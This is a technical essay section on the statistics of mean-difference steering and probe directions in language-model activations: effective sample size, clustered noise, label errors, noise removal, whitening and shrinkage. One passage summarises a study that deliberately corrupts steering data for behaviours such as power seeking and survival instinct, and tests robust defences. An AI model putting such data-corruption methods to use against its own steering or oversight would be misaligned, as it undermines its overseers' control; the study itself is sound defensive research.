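| Model | AUROC of the direction | Change in flip rate, percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
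| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

They conclude that a direction's AUROC predicts whether ablating it matters, but its significance does not. The Llama result supports the claim about significance, because its interval excludes a reduction as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. The result for Qwen2.5-1.5B is inconclusive, because its interval includes a reduction of 4.8 points and the two Qwen estimates differ by only about one standard error. Three models are too few to establish that AUROC predicts the effect.

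### When the test finds nothing

The most common reason for a non-significant result may be too few examples. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, only 17 questions produced both a flip and a hold, and the AUROC was 0.678, just below the threshold of 0.686. Qwen2.5-1.5B had a lower AUROC of 0.632 but was well above its threshold because it had 61 such questions. Aamir and Bin Adil rightly call the smaller model's result underpowered. Its positive control still scored 1.000, so the control did not reveal the low power.

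The experimenter may also have looked at the wrong layer or token. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, studied five kinds of task in Gemma-2-2B, including arithmetic and capital cities. At layer 15 of 26, a nonlinear probe could recover the correct answer for more than 70% of prompts in every task, while applying the model's output layer to the same activations recovered none. Steering with a mean difference had little or no effect at the middle layer but worked in later layers. Billa concludes that the information was present earlier in a nonlinear form. The output layer is only one way to read activations, though, so the class means may still have differed.

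Some traits might not shift the mean. Suppose sarcasm moves the activation one way in questions and by the same amount the opposite way in statements. With equal numbers of each, the shifts cancel and δ is zero, however many examples there are. Testing questions and statements separately would reveal both shifts.

A non-significant result therefore cannot show that there is no difference. Chen, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Testing the Deviation of a High-dimensional Mean*, describe an equivalence test, which reverses the hypotheses. The researcher first chooses the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is larger than this, and the researcher concludes that the difference is negligible only if there is strong evidence against that hypothesis. Regulators use this approach to decide whether a generic drug can replace a branded one. Chen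 and colleagues' version allows the number of dimensions to grow in proportion to the number of examples, but it requires the largest noise variance along any direction to stay bounded. That requirement may not fit a residual stream with a few dominant directions.

#### Reporting the smallest detectable effect

A simpler option is to report how large a difference the test could have found. The shuffles already contain the necessary information. Let s be the standard deviation of the squared length of the shuffled vectors. If the shuffled values are roughly normal, a one-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power when

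|δ|² ≈ 2.49 × s

The factor is the same as in the earlier detection threshold. With 100 examples per class and unit noise in each of 4,096 dimensions, s is 1.81, so the smallest detectable |δ|² is 4.5 and the smallest detectable D is 2.1. A suitable report would be "no significant difference; 80% power to detect D = 2.1". Readers could then see that the experiment provides very little evidence about a trait with D = 0.5.

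Adding 1.64 × s to the noise-corrected squared length and taking the square root also gives an upper limit on the effect. If the corrected squared length in this example is 1.0, |δ| is unlikely to be above about 2.

These shortcuts are unreliable when a few directions dominate the noise. If the same total variance is spread over only 20 equally noisy dimensions that include δ, the smallest detectable length is about 9.3 instead of 2.1, and the normal approximation gives only 8. The experimenter can avoid the approximation with a graded positive control, planting vectors of several known lengths to find which length the test detects 80% of the time. The labels should be shuffled before each vector is planted, to remove most of any real difference, and every run should include the search over layers. Testing vectors along both noisy and quiet directions is useful because a held-out AUROC is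 much more sensitive to a shift of the same length along a quiet one.

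## When do examples count for less than their number?

Examples that share a prompt, topic, question, author or template also share some of their noise, and adding more examples from the same group does not average out that shared noise. The formulas so far assume independent noise. When the noise isn't independent, the effective sample size (the number of independent examples that would give the same error) can be far below the actual count. A direction averaged from 500 activation differences may be no more accurate than one averaged from 24 independent differences (own calculation, as are all unsourced figures below).

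### Shared and individual noise

Suppose a dataset has G topics with m contrast pairs on each. Each pair's difference is δ, plus a deviation common to every pair on that topic, plus a deviation of its own. Let ρ be the share of the total variance T_Δ that comes from the common deviation. The average over all pairs contains G independent topic deviations and Gm individual ones, so its expected squared error is

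ρT_Δ/G + (1 − ρ)T_Δ/(Gm)

Dividing T_Δ by this error gives

effective sample size = Gm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to safety benchmarks, whose prompts often come from a fairly small number of templates.

With 20 topics, five paraphrases of each and ρ = 0.5, the 100 pairs count as about 33 independent pairs. Doubling the paraphrases to ten per topic would raise this only to 36, while doubling the topics to 40 would raise it to 67. With 20 topics, the count stays below G/ρ = 40 however many paraphrases are added.

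Contrast pairs have this problem too, because subtraction cancels only what the two members have in common. If both texts in a pair are recipes, whatever marks them as recipes cancels. But politeness may look different in recipes than in legal letters, and any such difference remains in every recipe pair.

### Five prompt pairs and 100 questions

In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors for 20 concepts, such as humour and hedging, in three models. For each concept, GPT-5 wrote 100 questions and five prompt pairs, each with one instruction to show the concept and one to avoid it. Each model answered every question under every instruction, which gave 500 activation differences per layer for each concept.

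Each difference now has a deviation from its prompt pair, one from its question and one from the particular combination. If their variances are V_P, V_Q and V_C, the average has an expected squared error of

V_P/5 + V_Q/100 + V_C/500

Suppose 500 differences are spread evenly over 5 prompt pairs, and the prompt pair accounts for a tenth of the variance while the rest is independent. The variance of their mean is then 0.1/5 + 0.9/500 = 0.0218 times the variance of a single difference, about the same as the mean of 46 independent differences would have.

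Robertson and colleagues measured the actual shares after scaling every difference to length 1. Prompt pairs accounted for 16% of the total sum of squares, questions for 42% and combinations for 42%. Five prompt pairs have only four independent deviations from their average, while 100 questions have 99. Adjusting for this gives variance shares of 18.7%, 30.5% and 50.8%. With these shares, the 500 differences count as 24 independent ones, and the prompt pairs cause 90% of the error.

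| Design | Differences | Effective size, 10% from the prompt pair | Effective size, measured shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 prompt pairs × 100 questions | 500 | 46 | 24 |
| 5 prompt pairs × 1,000 questions | 5,000 | 50 | 27 |
| 10 prompt pairs × 100 questions | 1,000 | 92 | 45 |
| 25 prompt pairs × 20 questions | 500 | 172 | 42 |
| 100 prompt pairs, each with its own question | 100 | 100 | 100 |

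The design in the last row has four times the effective sample size of the original, with a fifth as many differences. That gain depends on the 100 prompt pairs varying as much as the original five, but a language model asked for 100 pairs may well write near-copies.

Robertson and colleagues call the prompt effect too small to matter, partly because reweighting the five pairs gave vectors with cosines above 0.99 with the original. But reweighting the same five pairs doesn't measure how much the vector would change with five new ones. The prompt effect matters more when the concept is weak. If |δ|² equals the variance of a single difference, an effective size of 24 still gives a cosine of 0.98 with the true direction. If |δ|² is 2% of that variance, the cosine is 0.57, compared with 0.95 for 500 independent differences.

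At least one of their concepts seems to have a serious problem of this kind. For "hallucinating" in Gemma 3 27B, the average cosine between differences from separate prompt pairs on the same question was only 0.73 times the average among all 500 differences. About a fifth of all comparisons are between differences that share a prompt pair, which raises the overall average. Under the three-component model, a ratio of 0.73 requires V_P to be at least 1.9 times |δ|². A direction computed from five prompt pairs could then have a cosine of at most about 0.85 with the true direction, however many questions the model answered. This limit is rough because the ratio is an average over layers and comes from activations at the last prompt token, while the steering vectors used averages over the response.

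### Tokens, repeated responses and fixed templates

Tokens from the same response share its topic and style, so they are not independent samples. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering methods, computes a mean difference by pooling the tokens of 72 responses with a concept and 72 without it. If each response had 200 tokens and all tokens in a response shared a tenth of the variance, the 14,400 tokens in each class would count as 689 independent ones. Longer responses could not raise this number above 720, or ten per response.

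Pooling tokens across responses also gives longer responses more weight. If response k supplies a share p_k of the tokens, and most of the error is shared by all tokens in a response, the pooled average is about as noisy as an average over 1/Σp_k² equally long responses. When the standard deviation of the lengths equals their mean, 72 responses count as about 36. Averaging within each response first, then across responses, avoids this loss.

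Sampling more responses to the same prompts has the same limited benefit as adding paraphrases. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes trait vectors built from five pairs of system prompts and 2,400 responses of each kind. If a tenth of the variance came from the prompt pair, 2,400 differences would count as 49 independent ones, compared with 46 for 500 differences. To account for this dependence, Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, uses the prompt as the unit of inference. One of the paper's misalignment rates comes from 2,100 responses to only 83 distinct prompts.

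*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. It found that responses to the same prompt were correlated (ρ = 0.171), so the 8,830 counted as about 1,716 independent responses, and the published error bars were about 2.3 times too narrow. The main effects still held in an analysis by prompt. Strong effects usually survive such a correction. In *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a test of safety judgements about images, grouping 10,709 related prompts into 1,410 clusters changed a gap between scores from 0.82 to 0.80.

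Using one template for the whole dataset is an extreme case, with G = 1. *Measured or Real?* (2026) points out that if one prompt wording makes every item easier, averaging over more items doesn't remove that shift. The data also can't show how large the shift is, because the wording never varies.

### False agreement between halves

If a random split puts pairs on the same topic in both halves, the topic's deviation appears in both and looks like signal. With 15 topics, four pairs on each and ρ = 0.3, random halves have an expected agreement of about 0.32 even when there is no trait. The Spearman-Brown conversion turns this into an apparent cosine of 0.69 with the true direction. For the design with five prompt pairs and 100 questions, the measured shares give an agreement of 0.91 without any trait, which converts to an apparent cosine of 0.98.

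*Shared clones make random cell halves look reproducible in pooled screens* (Huang, 2026) measures this effect in genetics, where researchers also compute mean differences in thousands of dimensions. They switch off a gene in some cells and compare the average activity of every gene in those cells with its average in control cells. The altered cells descend from a limited number of original cells, and the descendants of each original, called a clone, resemble each other.

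Huang looked at genes that were already inactive in the cells, so switching them off should have had no effect. Yet the differences from two random halves had a positive dot product for 96% to 100% of these genes. When the halves came from separately altered cells, the figure was 48% to 55%, about chance level. In one donor's cells, the median cosine was 0.27 for random halves and 0.002 for halves from separately altered cells.

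More cells did not help. As the number per half rose from 23 to 92, the dot product between random halves stayed at about 7.1, while their correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.24 because the noise from individual cells shrank. The Spearman-Brown formula predicted this rise almost exactly, but it was predicting agreement within the same clones. The experiment started with around 500 altered cells per gene, yet a typical gene's cells behaved as if they came from 12 or fewer equally large clones, depending on the donor.

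Groups of related examples can matter even when they explain little of the variation. In a screen of brain organoids, clones explained only about 1% of the variation between cells, but the apparent signal between random halves fell by 31% when Huang kept all the cells from each clone in the same half.

The remedy for text is to keep each group whole when splitting the data, as the three-language sentiment study did with topics. When a design crosses prompt pairs with questions, the examples are grouped both by prompt pair and by question. Splitting only by prompt pair leaves the same questions in both halves, which produces a false agreement of about 0.04 at the measured shares. Using half the questions for two of the prompt pairs and the other half for the remaining three also removes this false agreement, but it discards half the differences.

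Some groups of examples are hard to separate. In the study by Said and colleagues, three native authors per language each wrote about a separate block of topics, so a split by topic can put one author's texts in both halves. The study could not test on new authors because its records of who wrote what were incomplete. Some of the measured agreement may therefore reflect the authors' habits.

### Shuffling whole groups

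Shuffling examples individually makes p-values too small because it treats noise shared between examples as independent. In the design with five prompt pairs, suppose a tenth of the variance comes from the pair and there is no trait. The real vector then has an expected squared length of 0.0218T_Δ, while flipping the sign of each of the 500 differences separately gives vectors with an expected squared length of only 0.002T_Δ. Since the expected squared length of the real vector is about 11 times as large, the test will almost always give a false positive.

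Flipping the signs of all 100 differences from a prompt pair together preserves the noise they share. The five pairs then count as five examples with 32 possible sign patterns, so the p-value for the length can't fall below 0.06. Adding a sixth prompt pair would lower this minimum to 0.03, but adding another thousand questions would not change it.

Strictly, this test can show a difference only on these 100 questions, because each question's deviation appears under all five prompt pairs. A claim about questions in general must also account for V_Q, although at the measured shares the questions cause only about 7% of the error.

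Another option is to average the differences within each prompt pair and apply Li's t-test for very small samples to the five averages. This can give smaller p-values, but it relies on the noise being spread over many dimensions. Standard errors adjusted for clustering need more groups. *GYROval* (2026), summarizing the statistical literature, puts the usual minimum at about 50. With 11 to 20 groups, it reports, tests at a nominal 5% level give false positives 8% to 12% of the time.

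For unpaired examples, the right way to shuffle labels in a permutation test depends on how the examples got their labels. If each author wrote only polite or only rude texts, the test should shuffle labels between authors, giving all of an author's texts the same label. If every author wrote equal numbers of both, the test can swap the two labels across all of an author's texts at once.

### Directions computed against the same comparison examples

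Researchers often save effort by computing directions for many traits against a single comparison set of examples that have none of those traits. The noise in that set's average then enters every direction. Suppose two traits and the comparison set have n examples each, and all three groups are pure noise with total variance T. The dot product of the two directions has an expected value of T/n, from the shared average, and each direction has an expected squared length of 2T/n. Their expected cosine is therefore 0.5, even though there is no signal.

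With n₁ examples per trait and n₀ comparison examples, shared noise alone gives an expected cosine of n₁/(n₁ + n₀). With one prompt per concept and 100 comparison words, as in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, it would add only about 0.01 to the cosine.

Dividing by a split-half ceiling does not fix the problem, because that correction assumes the two halves have independent errors. *Measured or Real?* makes the same point about scores from a single training run, which share noise that no reliability correction can remove.

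De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*. They trained a model to write text that strongly activates a given direction, and tested it on mean-difference directions for the AxBench concepts. Each direction came from 48 responses with the concept and 48 without it, and the 48 without it were the same for every concept in a genre. The median cosine between directions in the same genre was 0.73.

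Shared noise with equal variances would give 0.5, so something real must also be common to these directions. Let K be the squared length of the real difference that all concepts in a genre share, U the squared length of the part specific to one concept, and N the noise T/48 in each average. If the specific parts are perpendicular to each other,

cosine ≈ (K + N) / (K + U + 2N)

Even with U = 0, a cosine of 0.73 requires K to be 1.7 times N, in which case shared noise contributes 0.27 and the real common difference contributes 0.46. Any concept-specific part lowers the noise's contribution further. For text concepts, a judge who read eight texts written from a direction picked the right concept from ten of the same genre 96% of the time, so there clearly is a concept-specific part. Noise alone could produce a cosine of 0.73 only if the negative responses varied 2.7 times as much as the positive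 ones.

The common difference may come from how AxBench collects its data. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive responses and the model to be steered wrote the negative ones, so every direction includes a difference between the two models' writing. Wu and colleagues also drew the positive instructions from the concept's own genre but the negative ones from text, code and mathematics together, which adds a real difference in genre to every text concept.

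Using more negative responses would shrink N but leave K unchanged. To separate N from K, we can estimate N directly as the total variance of the negative activations divided by 48, and subtract it from the dot product of the two directions. We can also compute each direction with its own set of negative responses, so that the noise terms average out of the dot product and any remaining similarity is real.

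Comparing one concept's positive responses with those for all the other concepts removes the common difference due to writer and genre, but the direction then contrasts that concept with others instead of with ordinary text. *Diversity by Design* (2025) shows that a similar common difference arises in genetics. When control cells differ systematically from all treated cells, the effects of unrelated treatments look alike.

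### Choosing the unit and spending the budget

The unit to count is whatever someone would have to write or collect again to repeat the study on new material. For a claim about politeness in general, that means new topics and new prompt pairs. If the claim is about five fixed prompts that a company will always use, the prompts are part of the definition of δ, and only the questions need to vary. Examples from the same unit should stay together in splits, cross-validation and shuffles. If examples share several things, the one with the fewest versions, such as three authors or five prompt pairs, often limits accuracy most.

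A new topic adds more than a new paraphrase because it brings a new common deviation as well as new individual noise. Paraphrases still help when new topics take a lot of work to produce. If starting a new group takes as much work as adding C examples, the error for a fixed amount of work is smallest with about √(C(1 − ρ)/ρ) examples per group. If a prompt pair takes as much work as ten questions and ρ = 0.1, this gives between nine and ten questions per prompt pair instead of 100.

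## What lowers the number of examples needed?

Matched pairs, correct labels and the removal of noisy directions can each cut the required number of examples severalfold. By the angle formula, the number needed for a given accuracy is proportional to the noise variance of one example divided by the squared length of δ. A remedy therefore has to reduce the noise or lengthen δ, and each one adds an assumption that may be false. (Figures without a source are own calculations.)

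The most direct way to check whether a remedy lowers the number of examples needed is to plot a learning curve on held-out data. The experimenter computes the direction with and without the remedy from 100, 200, 400 and 800 training examples, and scores both versions on the same held-out examples. If the direction computed with the remedy from 200 examples scores as well as the one computed without it from 800, the remedy has cut the number of examples needed by a factor of four. If the score without the remedy levels off below the score with it, the remedy is correcting an error that more data would not fix. Any settings for the remedy should be chosen on a third part of the data, separate from the training and held-out examples.

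### Matched pairs

If the noise in the two members of a pair has correlation ρ, the total variance of their difference is 2T(1 − ρ) instead of 2T. The required n falls by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ), which is five when ρ is 0.8. For the weak trait (D = 0.5 in 4,096 dimensions), reaching a cosine of 0.71 would then take about 6,600 pairs instead of 33,000 unpaired examples per class.

A small pilot is enough to estimate ρ. The estimate is 1 minus the ratio of the total variance of the pair differences to the sum of the two classes' total variances. At ρ = 0.8, matching is worthwhile unless a matched pair takes more than five times as much work as an unmatched one.

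Pairing is meant to leave the trait as the only difference between the two texts, but Xenos and colleagues point out that the texts may also differ systematically in topic, style, formatting or length. For example, a language model that rewrites polite letters as rude ones may also shorten them, and pairing makes the estimate of that length difference more precise too. Held-out pairs from the same source would differ in the same unintended ways, so the test texts should be unpaired and come from other writers.

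### What label errors cost

Swapping the two members of a pair reverses its contribution to the average. If a random fraction e of the pairs are swapped, the expected mean difference shrinks from δ to (1 − 2e)δ, while the noise perpendicular to δ stays the same. The required n then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)². When 20% of pairs are swapped, this factor is 2.8, so 1,000 pairs give a direction only as accurate as 360 correct pairs would. Checking 400 of the pairs by hand, correcting any that are swapped, and discarding the other 600 would give a better direction.

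Replacing pairs with irrelevant text does less damage than swapping them, because irrelevant pairs add nothing to the signal while swapped pairs subtract from it. If the replacements are about as noisy as the originals, replacing a fraction e of the pairs multiplies the number needed by 1/(1 − e)², so replacing 40% does as much harm as swapping 20%.

Both formulas assume that the errors are random. If annotators mostly mislabel sarcastic texts, the errors also change the direction of δ, and more data will not correct this. If a fraction e of the held-out labels in each class is wrong, the AUROC's distance from 0.5 is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so a true AUROC of 0.70 appears as 0.62 when 20% of the labels are wrong. It is best to label the test set most carefully.

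### The corruption study

Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, deliberately corrupted steering data for six behaviours, including power seeking and survival instinct. They used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 7-billion-parameter Mistral and OLMo models. Each behaviour had 800 training pairs and 200 test pairs. They chose the steering strength using the vector computed from clean data and kept it fixed. They then measured how far steering moved the model's preference between two answers.

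Anderson and colleagues first replaced up to 40% of the data with sentences made of random characters. The vector became shorter, but its direction hardly changed, and steering usually changed little. Swapping the labels shortened the vector much more, also with little change in direction, and for most behaviours steering became clearly worse once more than 20% were swapped. These results fit the arithmetic above, since 40% irrelevant pairs and 20% swapped pairs both leave 60% of the signal's length. Anderson and colleagues note that retuning the steering strength would undo almost all of this damage.

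Pairs from a different behaviour changed the vector's direction and sometimes made steering induce that behaviour too. This is a planted confound, so a larger sample would not remove it. Repeating some of the tests with 8,068 training examples made the results vary less between runs, but corruption did about as much harm as before.

The best defence was to replace the plain average with an estimator by Lee and Valiant. It uses the ordinary mean to find the central part of the data, gives less weight to points further out, and averages again. With up to 30% random text, the resulting vector steered as well as one computed from the clean examples alone. The estimator also restored much of the length lost to swapped labels, but didn't correct the small change in angle. Most other robust estimators had almost no effect, and one often found no outliers. Applying robust averaging to pair differences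 usually worked less well than applying it to each class.

The Lee-Valiant estimator assumes that the bad examples are a minority and lie far from the good ones. It was unreliable when the behaviour in the bad examples resembled the intended one. In one such case it gave less weight to the good examples and moved the vector towards the unwanted behaviour. Comparing the estimator with the plain mean on clean held-out examples would reveal this problem, as would reading the examples it weights least.

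### Why weak traits are less forgiving

These behaviours steer well, and 800 pairs is far more than the 100 to 150 that most behaviours needed in Braun's convergence experiment. The table uses 800 pairs each to compare the weak trait with a behaviour that barely reaches a cosine of 0.90 in that experiment. For the weak trait, the noise in the two members of a pair is independent.

| Pairs swapped | Signal length left | Factor on required n | Cosine with the true direction, strong behaviour | Cosine with the true direction, weak trait |
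|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| 40% | 20% | 25 | 0.71 | 0.03 |

Swapping 20% of the pairs multiplies the number of examples needed by the same factor for both traits. The strong behaviour already has more examples than it needs, so its cosine falls by 3%, while the weak trait's falls by 40%. The number of examples needed to detect the weak trait rises by the same factor, from 1,800 to 5,000 per class.

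Swapped labels shorten a strong behaviour's vector without turning it much, because most of the vector is signal. The weak trait's vector is mostly noise. With 800 pairs, the noise is about 3.2 units long, compared with 0.5 for the signal. Swapped labels hardly change this vector's length, but they turn it further from the true direction.

Robust averaging can't correct for mislabelled examples of the weak trait either, because no estimator could pick them out as outliers. A mislabelled example lies about 64.002 units from the mean of the class it was put in, while a correct one lies 64.000 units away.

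### Removing the noisiest directions

Suppose we delete a few directions from the activation space, and they contain a share f of the noise variance and a share g of the squared length of δ. The required n falls by a factor of

(1 − g) / (1 − f)

This helps only if g is smaller than f. It also changes what is being estimated to the part of δ that remains, whose cosine with the original δ is √(1 − g).

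Measured values of f vary widely. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that, in two tasks, a truth probe's direction held about 1% of the variance in activations, while the noisiest direction perpendicular to it held 33% to 36%. If that noisy direction contained no signal, removing it would reduce the required n by about a third.

Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, found a far more dominant direction in two small Qwen models. They computed directions for eight emotions from 7,417 labelled comments and used 12,810 neutral comments to find the main directions in which activations ordinarily vary. At the layers they selected, one direction accounted for over 99% of the neutral variance. Removing the main neutral directions at each layer raised the average held-out AUROC for emotions from 0.616 to 0.883 in the smaller model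 and from 0.611 to 0.891 in the larger.

An improvement that large could occur even if the emotion directions had enough examples. Even a perfectly estimated direction measures emotion poorly if a small part of it lies along an axis with 99% of the variance, because that axis dominates the scores. Khan and colleagues didn't vary the number of examples, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right. There is better evidence that the direction itself improved. They combined the emotions into one positive-minus-negative direction and compared it with a sentiment direction computed from tweets. In the smaller model, removing the neutral directions raised the cosine between the two from 0.076 to 0.717. Steering with the cleaned direction also had more effect than steering with any of 50 random directions, which was not true of the raw direction.

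When a classifier was instead trained to predict sentiment from the eight emotion scores, cleaning slightly lowered its accuracy in all four comparisons. One likely reason is that a trained classifier can weight the scores so that their shared noise cancels, and therefore gains little from having that noise removed beforehand.

Finding the cause of a dominant direction before deleting it is useful because, if the cause is the first token of each text, excluding that token is simpler. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the leading direction in GPT-2 accounted for 97% of the variance, but only 4% after excluding the first token. In Pythia-160M, the same exclusion lowered the share only from 92% to 88%. The Qwen direction might also come from the first token. Khan and colleagues averaged over all the tokens in a text, which would make the first token's contribution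 depend on the text's length. Recomputing the direction without that token would test this.

Removing the main directions can also remove the trait. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) compares two collections of text and finds that the two leading directions account for a disproportionate share of the difference between the collections. If the deleted directions held 30% of the noise and half of the squared signal, the required n would rise by 40%, and the cosine with the original δ could not exceed 0.71. Format is at particular risk. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a case in which deleting the top direction removed the format from a model's response, and deleting the top three changed its reasoning.

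Finding the directions from neutral text reduces this risk, assuming the trait hardly varies in that text. Neutral text needs no trait labels, so it can be plentiful, but some studies use little. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) used 40 neutral stories, which can reveal a dominant direction but not the many smaller ones. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) used 250 neutral stories and reports that the correct emotion ranked 3.9th out of 23 on average after cleaning, compared with 12th by chance. Judging whether the cleaning helped requires comparing this ranking with the one before cleaning.

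### Whitening

Whitening rescales the activations so that the noise is equal in every direction and uncorrelated. It keeps every direction but gives the noisy ones less weight. For a cosine of 0.71, with the angle measured in each version's own coordinates, the required n falls by a factor of

(T/d) × (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) / |δ|²

Whitening cuts n tenfold if δ lies along axes with a tenth of the average noise variance, but raises n tenfold if those axes have ten times the average.

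In 4,096 dimensions, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, but they can be estimated from the activations of unlabelled texts. Including texts that show the trait does no harm, because they add a multiple of δδᵀ to the covariance, which changes the length of Σ⁻¹δ but not its direction. With too few texts, whitening magnifies axes whose variance looks low only by chance, as Hotelling's T² does. *Whitening Spherical Gaussian Mixtures in the Large-Dimensional Regime* (2025) shows that this distorts the class means and derives a correction.

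Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, used a covariance estimate that adjusts each variance to offset such errors. They tested trained classifiers rather than mean differences. On bird photographs whose backgrounds usually matched the species, whitening raised accuracy in the worst-performing group by 13.5 percentage points. It made no significant difference on a language task where negation words were the misleading clue. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the misleading features are the high-variance ones.

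Whitening mainly helps with reading a trait, since Sadeghi and Becker found that steering works better close to the plain mean difference. For steering, Xenos and colleagues developed a filter that keeps the part of the mean difference in directions where the target concept's examples vary more than those of other concepts. In their planted-topic experiment, the filter cut the loss in steering score from 46% to 12%. It needed no topic labels, but it did need examples of other concepts. Five to ten other concepts gave most of the benefit, and 50 did worse than 20. The filter assumes that the unwanted variation also appears in those concepts, and that each has enough examples to estimate its spread.

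### Shrinkage

The James-Stein estimator, described in *James-Stein estimation for quantum sensing schemes* (2026), pulls a noisy vector towards zero to correct its excess length, which reduces the expected squared error. If each coordinate has error variance s², the estimator multiplies the whole vector by

1 − (d − 2)s² / |v|²

The shrinkage factor is a single number, so every coordinate shrinks in the same proportion and the direction stays the same. For the weak trait with 100 examples per class, the factor is typically about 0.0035. The vector shrinks from 9 units to 0.03, and its cosine with the true direction is still 0.055. The factor is negative in about 44% of samples, which would reverse the vector. The usual remedy, the positive-part version in *Improving the James-Stein estimator via q-number shrinkage* (2026), sets such vectors to zero. This kind of shrinkage can help someone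 who steers with the raw vector at a fixed multiplier, but it can't improve an AUROC.

Pulling the estimate towards another vector changes its direction. *Tuning-Free Covariance-Aware Sequential Shrinkage for Multi-Source Estimation* (2026) uses an estimate from a related dataset as the target. According to the paper, this should beat James-Stein when the two true vectors are close and the related dataset is large. Suppose a related trait is as weak as ours, its true direction has a cosine of 0.8 with ours, and we have 10,000 examples of it per class. Its estimated direction would have a cosine of about 0.39 with our trait's true direction, seven times the cosine we would get from our own estimate with 100 examples.

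This method also assumes that the traits are related. Researchers can test that assumption on held-out examples of the target trait, and use a validation set to choose how far to pull the trait's estimated direction toward those of the related traits.

### Ridge-regularised probes

A ridge penalty discourages large weights in a trained classifier, which limits how closely the classifier can fit the noise. With a very heavy penalty and balanced classes, logistic regression gives the mean-difference direction in the coordinates used for training. A lighter penalty lets the classifier correct for correlations between coordinates, at the risk of fitting noise.

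In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) rescaled each coordinate to equal variance and fitted logistic regression with a penalty chosen on validation data. They tested six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets, including sentiment, sarcasm and factual claims. Accuracy averaged over all layers was 81.9%, 7.2 percentage points higher than for the raw mean difference. At the best layer it was 86.6%, a gain of 4.0 points. Logistic regression with a fixed penalty beat the mean difference by only about 0.9 points at the best layer, so tuning the penalty mattered a great deal.

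Part of the gain may come from the threshold, because the mean-difference probe used the midpoint between the class averages. Comparing AUROCs would remove that disadvantage. Gao and colleagues didn't measure how many more examples the mean difference would need to match RAPTOR. Their judged comparison of steered text tested RAPTOR against a different method, so it doesn't show that RAPTOR steers better than a mean difference.

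In tests that repeatedly dropped a random 20% of the data, the mean difference was more stable on average. RAPTOR's median stability was 0.90, or 0.81 with a fixed penalty. These cosines are high partly because any two reduced datasets share about 80% of their examples. A mean difference from pure noise would score 0.80, and a score of 0.90 would imply a cosine of only 0.71 with the true direction.

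The method requires a validation set large enough to choose the penalty. With a few dozen validation examples, the penalty that scores best may do so by chance, and only a separate test set would show this.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one with 131,072 features for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers ranked the features by the difference between their class averages, divided by their variances. They multiplied the top-ranked features by 10 to 100, rebuilt the activations and computed the mean difference from the rebuilt activations. This lengthens δ if the chosen features represent the concept, but otherwise it amplifies noise.

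The table shows how much steering raised the share of responses with the desired behaviour, in percentage points, over 50 prompts per concept.

| Concept | Plain mean difference | Denoised |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 18 | 24 |
| Corrigibility | 28 | 30 |
| Myopic reward | 12 | 18 |
| Amazon reviews | 38 | 44 |
| Political speech | 20 | 36 |
| Twitter sentiment | −2 | 2 |

All six improved, but a gain of 6 points is a change in only three of the 50 prompts, and the standard error of a rate near 30% over 50 prompts is about 6.5 points. Zhao and colleagues also tried 35 combinations of feature count and multiplier, as well as many steering strengths. If they used the same 50 prompts to choose which settings to report, luck could account for much of the gain.

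Choosing features can itself select noise. Even with meaningless labels, about 60 of 131,072 normally distributed features would differ between the classes by more than 3.5 standard errors, and the method would amplify them. Repeating the selection with shuffled labels would show how much apparent signal it creates. A fair test would choose the features and multiplier on one set of prompts and compare both vectors on new ones, each at its own best steering strength.
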